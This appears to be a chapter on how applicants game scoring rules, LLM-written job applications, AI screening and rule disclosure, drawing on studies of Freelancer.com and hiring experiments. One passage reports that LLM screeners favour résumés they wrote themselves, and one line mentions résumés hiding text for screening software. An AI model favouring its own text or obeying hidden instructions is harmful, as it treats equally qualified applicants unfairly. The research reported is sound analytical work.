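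The lottery removes the burden of padding and the difference between the groups, but on average it admits 22.5 unqualified people and rejects 27.5 qualified ones. That total of 50 mistakes is the same as under a cut-off of 65 when the burden of padding is 0.1 for everyone. With a steeper lottery, in which the chance of admission rises from zero to one over slightly more than ten points around 60, there would be half as many mistakes and padding would still not be worthwhile.

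For this to work, Brackwater needs to know the lowest cost per point that any applicant faces. If a point cost only 0.04, the gentler lottery would make padding worthwhile again, and everyone from 45 up could pad their way to 70. Brackwater would also have to stop people from applying repeatedly, since an applicant at 55 has a 25% chance in one draw but a 68% chance of winning at least one of four. And it would have to explain to a rejected applicant with 65 points why someone with 55 got in.

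Two models from Huang, Alkarmi and Liu use a ladder of tests instead, with a higher reward at each level. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, a person moves up, moves down, or stays put if the classifier abstains, which it does more often when it is less certain. Someone rated 90% likely to be qualified has a 58% chance of moving up, a 36% chance of staying put and a 6% chance of moving down. If the tests get harder in small enough steps, a person who never games can do better in the long run than one who never improves, even though gaming takes less effort. If the steps are badly chosen, completely unqualified people can reach very high levels.

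*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* removes the element of chance and adds a leg-up, which is a boost to skill from reaching a higher level. For example, a teacher may give extra attention to a pupil who did well in the last exam. The leg-up affects how hard a test should be. If people keep 80% of their skill from one round to the next and the leg-up adds 2 points, it can sustain a skill of 10 without further effort, since 80% of 10 plus 2 is 10. If the pass mark is below 10, people may game the test and then rely on the leg-up to raise their skill. If it is much higher than 10, the effort of keeping up the skill outweighs the reward, so people close enough to pass by gaming do so and the rest give up. A pass mark between these extremes can make honest effort the best choice for people who are already close to it. Huang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a well-spaced series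 of pass marks can take people to any level without gaming.

These results hold only when the relationship is long, the rewards keep rising, and people know the pass marks and care about the future. A lender that reviews credit limits every year or a firm with several grades of promotion might meet those conditions, but Brackwater's one-off hiring doesn't.

### People who do not know the rule

One objection to these scoring rules is that applicants rarely know an employer's formula, and few would calculate the best response if they did. The Kenyan experiment suggests that the objection is strongest when the rule is hidden. When people did not know the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that the rule rewarded. When they had the formula and calculator, 75.4% were, although most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive. Björkegren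 and colleagues predicted a hidden rule's performance best by assuming that people would not change their behaviour, but their model of manipulation gave better predictions for a disclosed rule.

Even for disclosed rules, the model overestimated the ordinary rule's error. It predicted a rise to $7.78, but the researchers observed $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule was much closer, at $4.02 compared with an observed $4.13. The model was therefore more reliable for predicting which rule would do better than for predicting how badly an easily manipulated rule would fail.

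Raising a cut-off to offset padding that doesn't happen can do as much harm as ignoring padding that does. If none of Brackwater's applicants pad their scores, a cut-off of 70 rejects 100 qualified people, while a cut-off of 60 makes no mistakes. Suppose again that there is a single group, for whom padding costs 0.1 a point, but that only some of those who would gain from padding do it, in the same proportion at every true score. The cut-off of 70 then makes fewer mistakes than the cut-off of 60 only if more than half of them pad. Brackwater would need evidence about its own applicants before raising the cut-off, and their beliefs about the scorer may matter as much as the cost of padding.

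People can also respond without knowing the formula, by copying someone who succeeded. Lv and colleagues model applicants who imitate accepted people similar to themselves. Suppose Brackwater's cut-off is 65 but the only successful applicant anyone knows scored 70. Someone with a true score of 62 who copies that person puts in 0.8 of effort when 0.3 would have been enough. Someone with a true score of 58 could get in with 0.7, but thinks it takes 1.2 and doesn't try. Copying wastes effort but also prevents some gaming. Couto and colleagues cite earlier work by Barsotti and others in which the harm to classification decreased as more people relied on imitation.

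A few people may also have learned the rule very well, even if the average response doesn't show it. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent several months studying how a lender approved loans, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. After working out the algorithm, the fraudster took $30,000 from the lender in one day and disappeared.

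## Job applications when writing costs nothing

Job applicants no longer need months of study to produce what a screener seems to select for. Since late 2022, anyone with access to a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, has been able to generate a tailored cover letter in seconds. When writing such a letter took effort, it could serve as a signal in Spence's sense.

The fullest evidence on what happened to this signal comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs, such as fixing a web page. Workers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the economist Anaïs Galdin says employers on the site get around 60 applications within a few minutes. That gives them good reason to look for quick signs of quality.

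### How tailoring lost its value

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Jesse Silbert study roughly 61,000 coding jobs posted on the site between January 2021 and July 2024 and the 2.7 million applications they drew. They split the data at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

To measure tailoring, they had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, compare proposals with the job posts they answered and give each proposal nine marks of 0, 1 or 2. Five marks are for tailoring, such as whether the worker has read the details and understood the goal of the task. The other four are for general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. The score is

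tailoring = (18 ÷ 28) × (2 × sum of the five tailoring marks + sum of the four general marks)

and runs from 0 to 18. A proposal that differs by less than 4% from another one by the same worker gets zero for all five tailoring marks. A perfect letter that someone sends to every employer therefore scores only 8 × 18 ÷ 28, or about 5.1. The average before ChatGPT was 5.2. On a small sample, the model's marks differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' marks differed from each other.

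Galdin and Silbert also measured effort as the time from a worker's first click on the job post to submitting the application. They had usable times for about 70% of applications. The average was 88 seconds before ChatGPT and 65 seconds in the later sample, which starts in March 2024. Before ChatGPT, the same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when they spent longer on it. The signal therefore reflected a minute or two of work that a language model could easily do instead.

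Before ChatGPT, one standard deviation more tailoring gave a proposal the same advantage with employers as a bid about $26 lower, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. In the later sample, the advantage was worth about $15. The value of each extra point on the tailoring score fell further, by almost two thirds, but scores had also become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points. These estimates allow for workers' reputation, country and speed in finding the post, and count only applications that the employer had probably looked at.

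The decline began soon after ChatGPT appeared and continued after April 2023, when Freelancer.com introduced its own tool for writing proposals. Tailoring scores varied more than before, so uniform proposals did not cause the decline. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could infer less about the worker from the difference.

Data on completed jobs suggest that employers were right to change their minds about tailoring. Before ChatGPT, each extra point of tailoring was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that the hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. The later sample of 1,659 hires showed no detectable relation. Workers who spent longer on an application still did better at the job, but employers could no longer see that effort in the text. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored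 lower on tailoring.

These results describe what people did on the site, but comparing two periods cannot show that language models caused the whole change. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and language models may have changed which coding jobs people outsource. The data also don't record each worker's ability.

### A simulated market without the signal

Galdin and Silbert used a simulation to isolate the effect of losing the written signal. In their model, each worker chooses a price and how much effort to put into a proposal, and effort is easier for able workers. Employers see the price and the proposal, and infer ability from how well the proposal is tailored. The researchers fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, inferring the ability and costs that would have made each worker's choice of price and time sensible. They then simulated the same market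 without the written signal, so that employers knew only the price and a few facts such as reputation and country.

| Simulated outcome | Change when the signal disappears |
|---|---|
| Hiring of workers in the top fifth of ability | 19% less often |
| Hiring of workers in the bottom fifth of ability | 14% more often |
| Average winning bid | down 5% |
| Workers' surplus | down 4% |
| Employers' surplus | up by less than 1% |
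| Total surplus | down 1% |

Surplus here is what each side gains from a hire minus what it gives up. Total surplus barely falls because employers pay less for the weaker workers they hire, and workers no longer spend time on proposals.

The shift in hiring depends on how ability relates to a worker's cost, meaning the lowest price they can accept. In the estimates, abler workers tend to have slightly higher costs (a correlation of 0.19), perhaps because they have better uses for their time. When employers can't see ability, they choose more by price and hire fewer of these workers. Hiring falls by 24% among workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost, and rises by 39% among those with equally high costs and the lowest ability. If abler workers had lower costs, employers choosing by price would have hired many of them anyway.

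The changes in the table are simulated and have not been observed. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that the direction of the change in hiring follows almost directly from the model. The data determine its size. The simulation is also an extreme case, because it removes all of tailoring's dollar value and gives employers no new way to judge applicants. In 2024, tailoring kept more than half of that value.

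### What employers did when the site added a writing tool

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website around the launch of its writing tool on 19 April 2023. The figures here come from the November 2026 revision, which covers 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare how letters changed for people with and without access. Employers could not see who had access or which letters the tool had written.

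Their measure of tailoring is simpler than Galdin and Silbert's. It measures how much a letter's wording overlaps with the job post, giving more weight to unusual words, so a letter that merely repeated the post would score well. By this measure, using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Weaker writers gained more. A worker whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained about half the average benefit from access to the tool.

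Access also seemed to raise a worker's chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by about 5%. Cui and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive, because it does not hold up in their tests for whether workers with and without access were already following different trends. Workers with access were far more active on the site to begin with.

The change in the market as a whole is clearer. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers who had recently hired on the site gave tailoring 51% less weight, compared with 28% less among those who had not. This is consistent with experienced employers noticing that letters had changed, although few employers hire often enough on the site to learn from how their recruits perform.

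The credit employers gave for tailoring fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. Some of the other letters were probably written with ChatGPT, which the researchers could not detect. Even so, employers appear to have become more suspicious of good letters in general, and a worker who wrote a careful letter by hand probably got less credit for it than before.

Cui and colleagues found no change in winning bids or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. These results are a reason not to present the simulated fall in pay as an observed one, but they don't refute the simulation. The tool wrote only about 17% of letters in the months after its launch, and the simulated fall in hiring (1.5% among employers who did not abandon the job) was small enough to miss easily. Neither study observes ability, so neither can show directly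 whether employers ended up with less able workers.

### Who gains most from the tool

An experiment can avoid that problem by recruiting writers whose expertise is known. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, run in 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators. About half took part in a hiring task and half in a similar task where entrepreneurs pitched to investors. In the hiring task, each writer had worked in only one of two fields, data science or management consulting, and wrote an application for each. They wrote first without ChatGPT and could then use it to revise. Evaluators with hiring experience in the field estimated the chance that the writer had worked in it. The researchers told the evaluators which applications had involved ChatGPT.

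Evaluators rated the ChatGPT versions about 4% higher for quality, but they put the average chance that a writer was an expert at 45% with or without the tool. Cowgill and colleagues estimate that evaluators became 4% to 9% less accurate at telling which writers were experts. The evidence for this is mixed. Evaluators' uncertainty clearly rose, and so did their errors on a logarithmic scale, but their average squared error hardly changed (0.30 without the tool and 0.31 with it).

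The researchers' model explains why the effect could go either way. An application's quality is the sum of the writer's expertise, the boost from the tool, some noise, and effort. Everyone makes the same effort in the model, so the employer can subtract it. Suppose expertise, boost and noise each have a variance of 1, and the noise is unrelated to the other two. Without the tool, the employer's best estimate of expertise has an average squared error of 0.5. With the tool, it is

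error = 1 − (1 + c)² ÷ (3 + 2c)

where c is the correlation between expertise and the boost. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, the error rises to 0.67. If weaker writers gain more, with c at −0.5, it rises to 0.88. If experts gain more, with c at 0.5, it falls to 0.44, and the employer is better off letting people use the tool. The break-even point is about 0.37, so it isn't enough for experts to gain slightly more than others.

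Across all the writers, Cowgill and colleagues found that non-experts gained slightly more from ChatGPT than experts did, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.072). The gap was wider among writers from English-speaking countries, but among writers from other countries, experts gained more. This is possibly because experts know their field's English vocabulary even if their general English is weak, so they can guide and correct the tool better than novices can. For writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT reduced evaluators' errors on the logarithmic measure. On the measure of uncertainty, the difference between the two groups of writers was not statistically clear.

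In an interview with Benzell and Fradkin in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill gives another example of a trained artist who can describe a picture more precisely than a beginner and gets better results from an image generator. Cowgill also suspects that tools often help weaker people more because strong candidates already score near the maximum on many tests. A harder task might leave experts more room to gain.

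### Whether recruiters know

The results also differ because Cowgill and colleagues' evaluators knew when ChatGPT had been involved, whereas employers on Freelancer.com had to guess. In an earlier draft, Cui and colleagues say this difference keeps their findings from being directly comparable with the experiment's. Employers who have to guess will tend to discount every polished letter, because they can't single out the ones that had help.

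*Labor Market Signals*, a study by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February 2026, reports two field experiments on cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the better letters did not bring more interview invitations. The improvement was mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. This fits Galdin and Silbert's finding that, before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com paid more for applicants who tailored their applications, but not detectably more for general writing quality.

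When recruiters in the second experiment learned which letters involved a language model, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. Disclosure therefore seems to protect the people who lost out on Freelancer.com, where even letters written without the site's tool earned less credit. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* quotes Niccolò Zaccaria, one of the researchers, as saying that the job market might come to resemble this experiment if the European Union made disclosure mandatory. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because applicants who expect recruiters to mark them down have a reason not to disclose, and software for detecting machine-written text is unreliable.

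Zaccaria also calls the results conservative, because the applicants' letters came from the free ChatGPT 3.5. The same applies to the other experiments and field data, which date from 2023 and 2024. Current models write far better, but it's unclear whether this helps experts or novices more. A model that needs no guidance gives an expert fewer chances to improve on its draft. On Freelancer.com, workers sent over three quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute of requesting them.

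### When a language model reads the application

People read the applications in these studies, but the reader may now be a language model too. More than half of organisations surveyed by the Society for Human Resource Management used AI to recruit in 2025, according to Hospitality Net's *AI hiring is here. It’s making companies — and job seekers — miserable*. That figure covers every use of AI in recruitment, not only scoring.

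A language model that scores applications may favour text it wrote itself. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed this bias in models judging news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They also found that the better they trained a model to recognise its own writing, the more strongly it preferred that writing.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models favoured résumés they had written themselves over those written by people or other models, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. For example, if 10% of those who wrote their own were shortlisted, 12% to 16% of those who used the employer's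 model would be. Simple measures that targeted the models' ability to recognise their own text cut the bias by more than half.

These hiring results are also simulated, so they don't show how often real applicants benefit. They do show a different problem from the ones on Freelancer.com. When everyone's letters improve, an employer can give letters less weight, but self-preference favors applicants who happened to use the model that scores them, and an employer who trusts the score has no reason to notice.

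If language models generally rate machine-written text too highly, using them as graders could also distort research. Galdin and Silbert used one model to score the tailoring of proposals that other models had helped write, so their scores for recent proposals may be too high. This probably does not explain their main result, because Cui and colleagues found a similar decline by counting shared words.

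Some applicants also hide text in their résumés for screening software to read. Such text turned up in about 1% of roughly 197,000 résumés. Any benefit fades as more applicants do the same.

### What employers use instead

On Freelancer.com, employers gave more weight to workers' records. Cui and colleagues found that the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past reviews, became 22% stronger after the tool's launch. Galdin and Silbert also estimate that a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth as much to employers as a price cut of about $28 before ChatGPT and $46 in the later sample.

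Reputation is harder to fake than a letter, and it did predict which workers would finish a job with five stars. But it was a poor replacement for what letters used to show. In the model, reputation, country and arrival time together explained only about 3% of the variation in the ability that workers had signalled through their letters. Relying on reputation also favours established workers over newcomers, who have no reviews and can't get any until someone hires them. First-time job seekers elsewhere face a similar problem.

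Evaluators in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues said they would pay 6% to 9% more for outside evidence when writers could use ChatGPT, or a little over $2 per application. In hiring, this evidence was a background check. In a separate survey, people with hiring experience most often named interviews as their preferred alternative to text. These are stated preferences, because nobody had to spend their own money or carry out the checks.

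Whether the alternatives predict job performance better depends on how an employer runs them. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reviewed decades of research in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Their estimated correlations with job performance were 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, 0.40 for tests of job knowledge and 0.33 for work samples. The correlations were lower for unstructured interviews (0.19) and years of experience (0.07).

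An older, much-quoted review by Schmidt and Hunter had estimated the correlation between work samples and job performance at 0.54. Sackett and colleagues argue that such estimates overcorrected for the fact that researchers usually have performance data only for people who were hired. The lower figures still differ greatly between methods. If Brackwater hired the top tenth of applicants on a work sample with a correlation of 0.33, it would gain about 0.58 standard deviations of job performance, by the same calculation as for its supervisors' ratings. Hiring the top tenth by years of experience would gain about 0.12.

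The figures have two weaknesses as a guide to replacing the cover letter. Most of the underlying studies measured job performance by supervisors' ratings, which are themselves flawed, and nearly all were done before applicants had language models. Applicants can now use a model on a take-home work sample just as they can on a letter, so an employer who wants to know what they can do unaided has to supervise the test. Supervision is unnecessary if recruits will use the same tools at work, but the task then has to be hard enough that good applicants do visibly better than weak ones when both use them.

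Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial contracts as another option. Brackwater could afford to pay perhaps thirty people for a day on its support desk. It would still need a cheap way to choose them from a thousand applicants, and the written application used to help with that.

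## Acting on a belief about what the machine rewards

Armstrong and Metaxa (2025) surveyed 448 computing students for *Navigating Automated Hiring* and found that 77% did not know how employers used their data and 83% had received no feedback. Applicants like these can still change what they show, but they do so by guessing what the software rewards, and many make the same guess.

### Looking analytical for an algorithm

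Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants and found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI to assess them. The pilot used two versions of a real event-planning job on Upwork, a freelancing website. One version said that an AI would assess applications, and the other that a human would. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), and averaged 4.41 for the AI and 4.02 for the human. With only 278 applicants, the difference is barely distinguishable from chance (p = 0.042), and the researchers could not guarantee that the two groups were alike. The question also asked applicants to describe themselves in a way that would convince their assessor, which encouraged them to adapt their answers.

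Study 3, a larger online experiment, included a group who would not be assessed. Participants rated how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.42 in the unassessed group, 5.60 among people who expected a human assessor, and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. Expecting either assessor made people claim to be more analytical, but the effect was more than twice as large for the AI. At least four days later, participants answered again, many of them for the other kind of assessor. Those who answered for both averaged 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human.

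Goergen and colleagues illustrated the possible effect on selection with a hypothetical employer that accepts anyone scoring above 6. They calculated that 27% of participants would pass only under AI assessment. This probably overstates the effect of the assessor, because people who faced the same kind of assessor twice also changed their answers somewhat. The figure also depends on a fixed cut-off. If Brackwater interviewed the fifty highest scorers and everyone exaggerated by the same amount, it would interview the same fifty people as if nobody had exaggerated.

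It therefore matters whether people exaggerate equally. In a sample representative of the US population, the researchers looked for differences by knowledge of AI, attitudes to it, experience of applying for jobs and personality, among other things. Only age clearly mattered, with younger people adapting more. This is somewhat reassuring for an employer that ranks applicants, but people may differ in ways the study did not measure.

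### Changing the belief

Four later experiments used a ranking task instead of a rating scale. Participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, and a good result could get them into a paid research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to between 10 (all at the top) and 26 (all at the bottom). The table gives the median totals, where a lower total means participants presented themselves as more analytical.

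| Third condition | Human assessor | Algorithm | Third condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 16 | – |
| Algorithm, after considering that one's expectations of it might be wrong | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Algorithm, after writing why it might focus on intuition too | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| AI assesses first, human makes the final decision | 20 | 18 | 19 |

When people questioned their belief about the algorithm, they stopped presenting themselves as more analytical to it than to a human. When they wrote down why it might focus on intuition, they presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people in the human condition did. This is better evidence that the belief causes the behaviour than a correlation would be. But in one experiment, 196 participants dropped out of the condition with the writing exercise, compared with 27 and 28 in the others, so those who stayed may have differed from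 the rest. The other exercise also told participants that the common belief was a misjudgment, and some may have answered as they thought the researchers wanted.

The effect was smaller, but still present, when a human made the final decision. Applicants will therefore probably still write partly for the machine if an employer adds a human reviewer to an automated filter.

All these effects are small. With a gap like the one in Study 3, a randomly chosen person who expects an AI assessor would describe themselves as more analytical than one who expects a human about 57% of the time. In the ranking task, the assessor accounted for around 1% of the variation between people. Apart from those in the pilot, participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and real job applicants may try harder to please the assessor. The studies also measured only how people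 described themselves, not how analytically they worked, so they cannot establish whether the unassessed answers were the accurate ones or how much validity an employer's assessment would lose.

Applicants can be wrong about what the machine rewards. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studied a commercial interview tool whose vendor served over 60% of the hundred largest US companies. The tool scored transcripts for communication, adaptability, dependability, composure and drive, plus problem solving for technical jobs or relationship building for content creators. An applicant who replaced a story about calming an angry customer with one about sorting error logs might well have lowered their score. That change would neither game the tool nor improve the applicant, and it would leave both the applicant and the employer worse off.

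### What job seekers try

The students Armstrong and Metaxa surveyed used many methods to get past automated filters. Of these students, 69% had practised for online coding tests, 57% had got a referral from someone at the company, and half had applied to more than 20 companies. Fewer had added keywords from the job description to their résumés (42%) or run their résumés through a scanner to see how software would read them (26%).

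The researchers then tested which of these methods predicted having at least one job offer. Only the share of applications that came with a referral did, though family income was also a predictor. Keywords, scanners, coding practice and mass applications made no detectable difference. This doesn't prove that those methods are useless, because the analysis covered fewer than 150 people, all from universities in Philadelphia, and some of them probably got offers after the survey. Students who were struggling may also have tried more methods, which would make the methods look less effective than they were.

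The result for referrals is easier to explain because a referral often lets the applicant bypass the résumé filter. Seeking a referral is a response to automated selection that isn't recorded in the features. An employer could have a valid score and still hire mostly people who were never scored.

### Who withdraws

Applicants can also respond by dropping out. Avery and colleagues advertised real programming, web design and content jobs in the US and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Some only had to click a link to confirm their interest, and 85% did. Others had to record answers to five questions with no interviewer present, and only 40% finished. The researchers invited another group to a live video call, and 68% took part, but this group had only 94 people.

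Most applicants who withdrew did so because they had to record an interview, not because software would score it. The researchers told some applicants that the hiring team would evaluate their answers and others that an AI would. Completion was 3 percentage points lower among those told an AI would, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Among applicants with résumé scores in the top tenth, 92% continued when they only had to click a link and 44% when they had to record an interview. The proportional loss was about the same as for applicants in general, so the recording did little to filter out weak candidates, and the employer lost about half of its strongest ones. Women were about as likely as men to continue when they only had to click a link, but 5 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview. Yet among those who did complete one, the AI tool rated women higher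 than professional recruiters rated them.

In a separate experiment, Avery and colleagues asked 606 people with suitable skills to imagine receiving one of the invitations. Participants guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants to a recorded interview but only 21% to a live one, and rated the recorded interview as less fair (6.6 out of 10, against 7.8). Both beliefs predicted how likely participants said they were to complete the interview. The average likelihood was 8.5 out of 10 when they were told that the employer had invited 3% of applicants, and 6.5 when they were told 75%. A recorded interview costs the employer little, so applicants reasonably infer that many others have received the same invitation.

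Disclosing the use of AI can have a larger effect at other stages. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would match them with employers. It was equally high among those told that humans would do the matching and those told nothing about it. The pattern of responses suggested that people were considering the quality of the match, the information used and the amount of competition. The effect was strongest among people with a background in science or technology, so unfamiliarity with AI is an unlikely explanation.

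Mistaken beliefs can deter people the machine would favour from applying. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, had 1,191 people in the UK write short applications and then decide whether to enter them. Entrants won £16 if their application ranked first out of four, and those who stayed out received £4. When GPT-4o replaced a human evaluator, the share of women who entered fell from 33.4% to 28.8%, and the share of men from 33.1% to 30.0%.

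The researchers had every application evaluated, including those that people chose not to enter, so they could see who had misjudged their chances. Women who had avoided competition in an earlier arithmetic task received the best evaluations of any group from the AI, but only 19% of them applied for AI evaluation, compared with 50% of women who had chosen to compete. This was an online game with small stakes, and field evidence does not always agree with it. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment, also by Avery and others, in which AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants for a technology job, because women expected less prejudice from it.

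### What choosing an interviewer reveals

Applicants seem far less reluctant about the machine when it holds a conversation and using it is optional. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied call-centre applicants in the Philippines who spoke to either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. When given the option, 78% chose the AI, and applicants with lower test scores were more likely to do so, according to an earlier abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in either case, so applicants were choosing only who interviewed them. Their choice may have had little to do with scoring. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* suggests that they liked being able to talk immediately, at a time that suited them.

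Whatever the motive, the choice helps predict ability if able people choose differently from others. Suppose Brackwater offered the choice to 500 able applicants and 500 others, and 350 of the able and 430 of the others chose the AI. Then 68% of those who chose a human would be able (150 of 220), compared with 45% of those who chose the AI (350 of 780). Brackwater could use the choice as a feature, even though applicants thought they were only picking a convenient interview.

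Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, built on an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. If firms ignore which interviewer applicants choose, applicants gain by picking the one that makes them look stronger, and firms hire more people who are a poor match. If firms use the choice without applicants realising, firms hire more accurately, able applicants gain and weaker ones lose. Once applicants know the choice counts, firms and able applicants gain only slightly, but weaker applicants are still worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random. These comparisons come from the model, since the firm did not run all three policies. They are a reason to be wary of offering applicants a choice as a courtesy and then scoring them on it.

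### Secrecy against disclosure

The argument for keeping a rule secret has three premises:

1. People game a rule more effectively when they know it.
2. Gaming makes the scores less accurate.
3. People who don't know the rule behave much as they would if there were no rule.

If all three hold, hiding the rule makes the scores more accurate. Opponents reply that people who don't know the rule act on false beliefs about it, and that rules leak, which gives insiders an advantage.

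The Kenyan experiment with phone data supports the first two premises, since the ordinary rule did much worse once participants knew the formula. But many of the features in that formula were easy to change, and a rule based on a supervised test gives people less to exploit, whether or not they know the rule.

Interviews provide evidence against the first premise. *From Opacity to Transparency*, by Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues in *Information Systems Research*, reports eight studies of how people behave when an algorithm evaluates them. Algorithmic evaluation increased interviewees' stress and their use of deception to make a good impression, compared with human evaluation. Transparency about the algorithm brought both close to the levels under human evaluation, although it could have helped people deceive more effectively. The two findings are compatible if people lie partly because they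 are anxious about a process they don't understand, and if an explanation of the process gives them less to exploit than an exact formula.

Decisions did not fully reflect the benefit. Human evaluators who could see AI scores relied on them too heavily and discounted their own judgement. The scores also did not distinguish honest interviewees from deceptive ones. An employer that explains its system to applicants therefore still has to check how its recruiters use its scores.

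The third premise is the weakest. Goergen and colleagues' participants knew nothing about the rule except that an AI would apply it, and that was enough to change how they described themselves. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, examine what such guesses do to accuracy. They define the price of opacity as

price of opacity = error when people guess the rule − error when they know it

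for a firm that has designed its rule on the assumption that people know it. A positive price means that the firm would do better to publish.

Brackwater's cut-off of 70 is a rule of this kind. The firm makes no mistakes with it when applicants know the cut-off and pad their scores by up to 10 points. If they all believe it is 65, those with true scores from 60 to 64 pad only to 65, and those from 65 to 69 don't pad because they think they have already passed. Brackwater then rejects 100 qualified people. If applicants all believe the cut-off is 75, those from 60 to 64 don't pad because they think it is out of reach, and the firm rejects 50 qualified people.

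In both cases, the wrong guess only keeps people out. Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in their model, everyone whose result changes because of a wrong guess would have got in under a published rule. Secrecy can therefore improve accuracy only by keeping out unqualified people who would otherwise have got in, and their share of all applicants is at most the published rule's error rate. If wrong guesses affect a share of applicants more than twice that error rate, most of those affected must be qualified. Secrecy then makes selection less accurate, which means the price of opacity is positive.

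The price can also be negative, as it would be for a cut-off of 60 if Brackwater could hide its test so well that nobody padded. Ghalme and colleagues show that a firm that can predict applicants' guesses can choose a rule to suit them, but hiding the rule usually makes those guesses harder to predict.

A simulation used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other, to estimate how much accuracy is lost when applicants have to guess the lending rule. Simulated applicants inferred the rule from a sample of earlier decisions, then changed features such as how much of their credit card limit they used. The loss was about 9 percentage points when they had seen few decisions, and still about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. These applicants responded as the theory assumed, and the outcome to be predicted was Prosper's own risk rating, not repayment. The simulation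 therefore shows that modest errors in people's guesses can substantially reduce accuracy, but not how much accuracy real lenders lose.

Rules leak, at least in part. Ghalme and colleagues mention a campaign in Germany that collected people's credit records to work out the credit-scoring company SCHUFA's secret formula. Outdated knowledge can be harmful too. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who respond to an average of past rules, as applicants do when universities publish last year's cut-offs. In the worst cases, the organisation makes many times more mistakes than if it had revealed the current rule, and the multiple can grow as people give more weight to older rules.

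The loan data also support the claim that secrecy favours insiders. When applicants had seen few earlier decisions, about half of the qualified people who would have got a loan under a published rule were turned down. One simulated borrower would have been approved without changing anything, but almost all of that person's contacts had been refused. The borrower drew the wrong lesson from those refusals, changed the application and was refused too. Publishing the rule would help such people, but students with referrals would keep their advantage because they can avoid the rule.

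The amount an organisation discloses therefore matters as much as whether it discloses anything. Some hiring laws require a notice that an AI will assess applications, but that notice alone gives people nothing accurate to act on and prompts them to guess. Brackwater could add that its test measures fault-finding and that a human interviewer will look for patience with customers. This would correct the belief that only analysis counts, and applicants who responded by practising would be improving their skills. It would be a mistake to announce that a line about a ticketing program is worth 30 points. Awarding 30 points for something anyone can type is also a mistake, and if the firm cut that weight before disclosing more, there would be little it needed to withhold.

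Telling people their own scores carries a different risk. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found that people who saw fundamentally wrong algorithmic scores of themselves shifted their behaviour towards what the scores predicted. A score that was wrong when disclosed can therefore look accurate when checked later.

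## Testing whether a score tracks the trait

Missing outcomes and badly chosen labels can make a weak score look accurate, just as disclosing scores can. Psychologists met the first two problems in written tests long before employers used screening software, and auditors have borrowed many of the psychologists' terms and methods.

### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the trait it is meant to measure. Nobody can observe the trait itself, so an auditor has to combine several kinds of evidence, such as whether the score agrees with other measures of the same trait and whether it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed.

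Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome, called the criterion, such as job performance. Testing it requires outcomes for people with low scores as well as high ones. It also requires a criterion that reflects the trait of interest. The hospital tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs well, but costs were a poor measure of illness.

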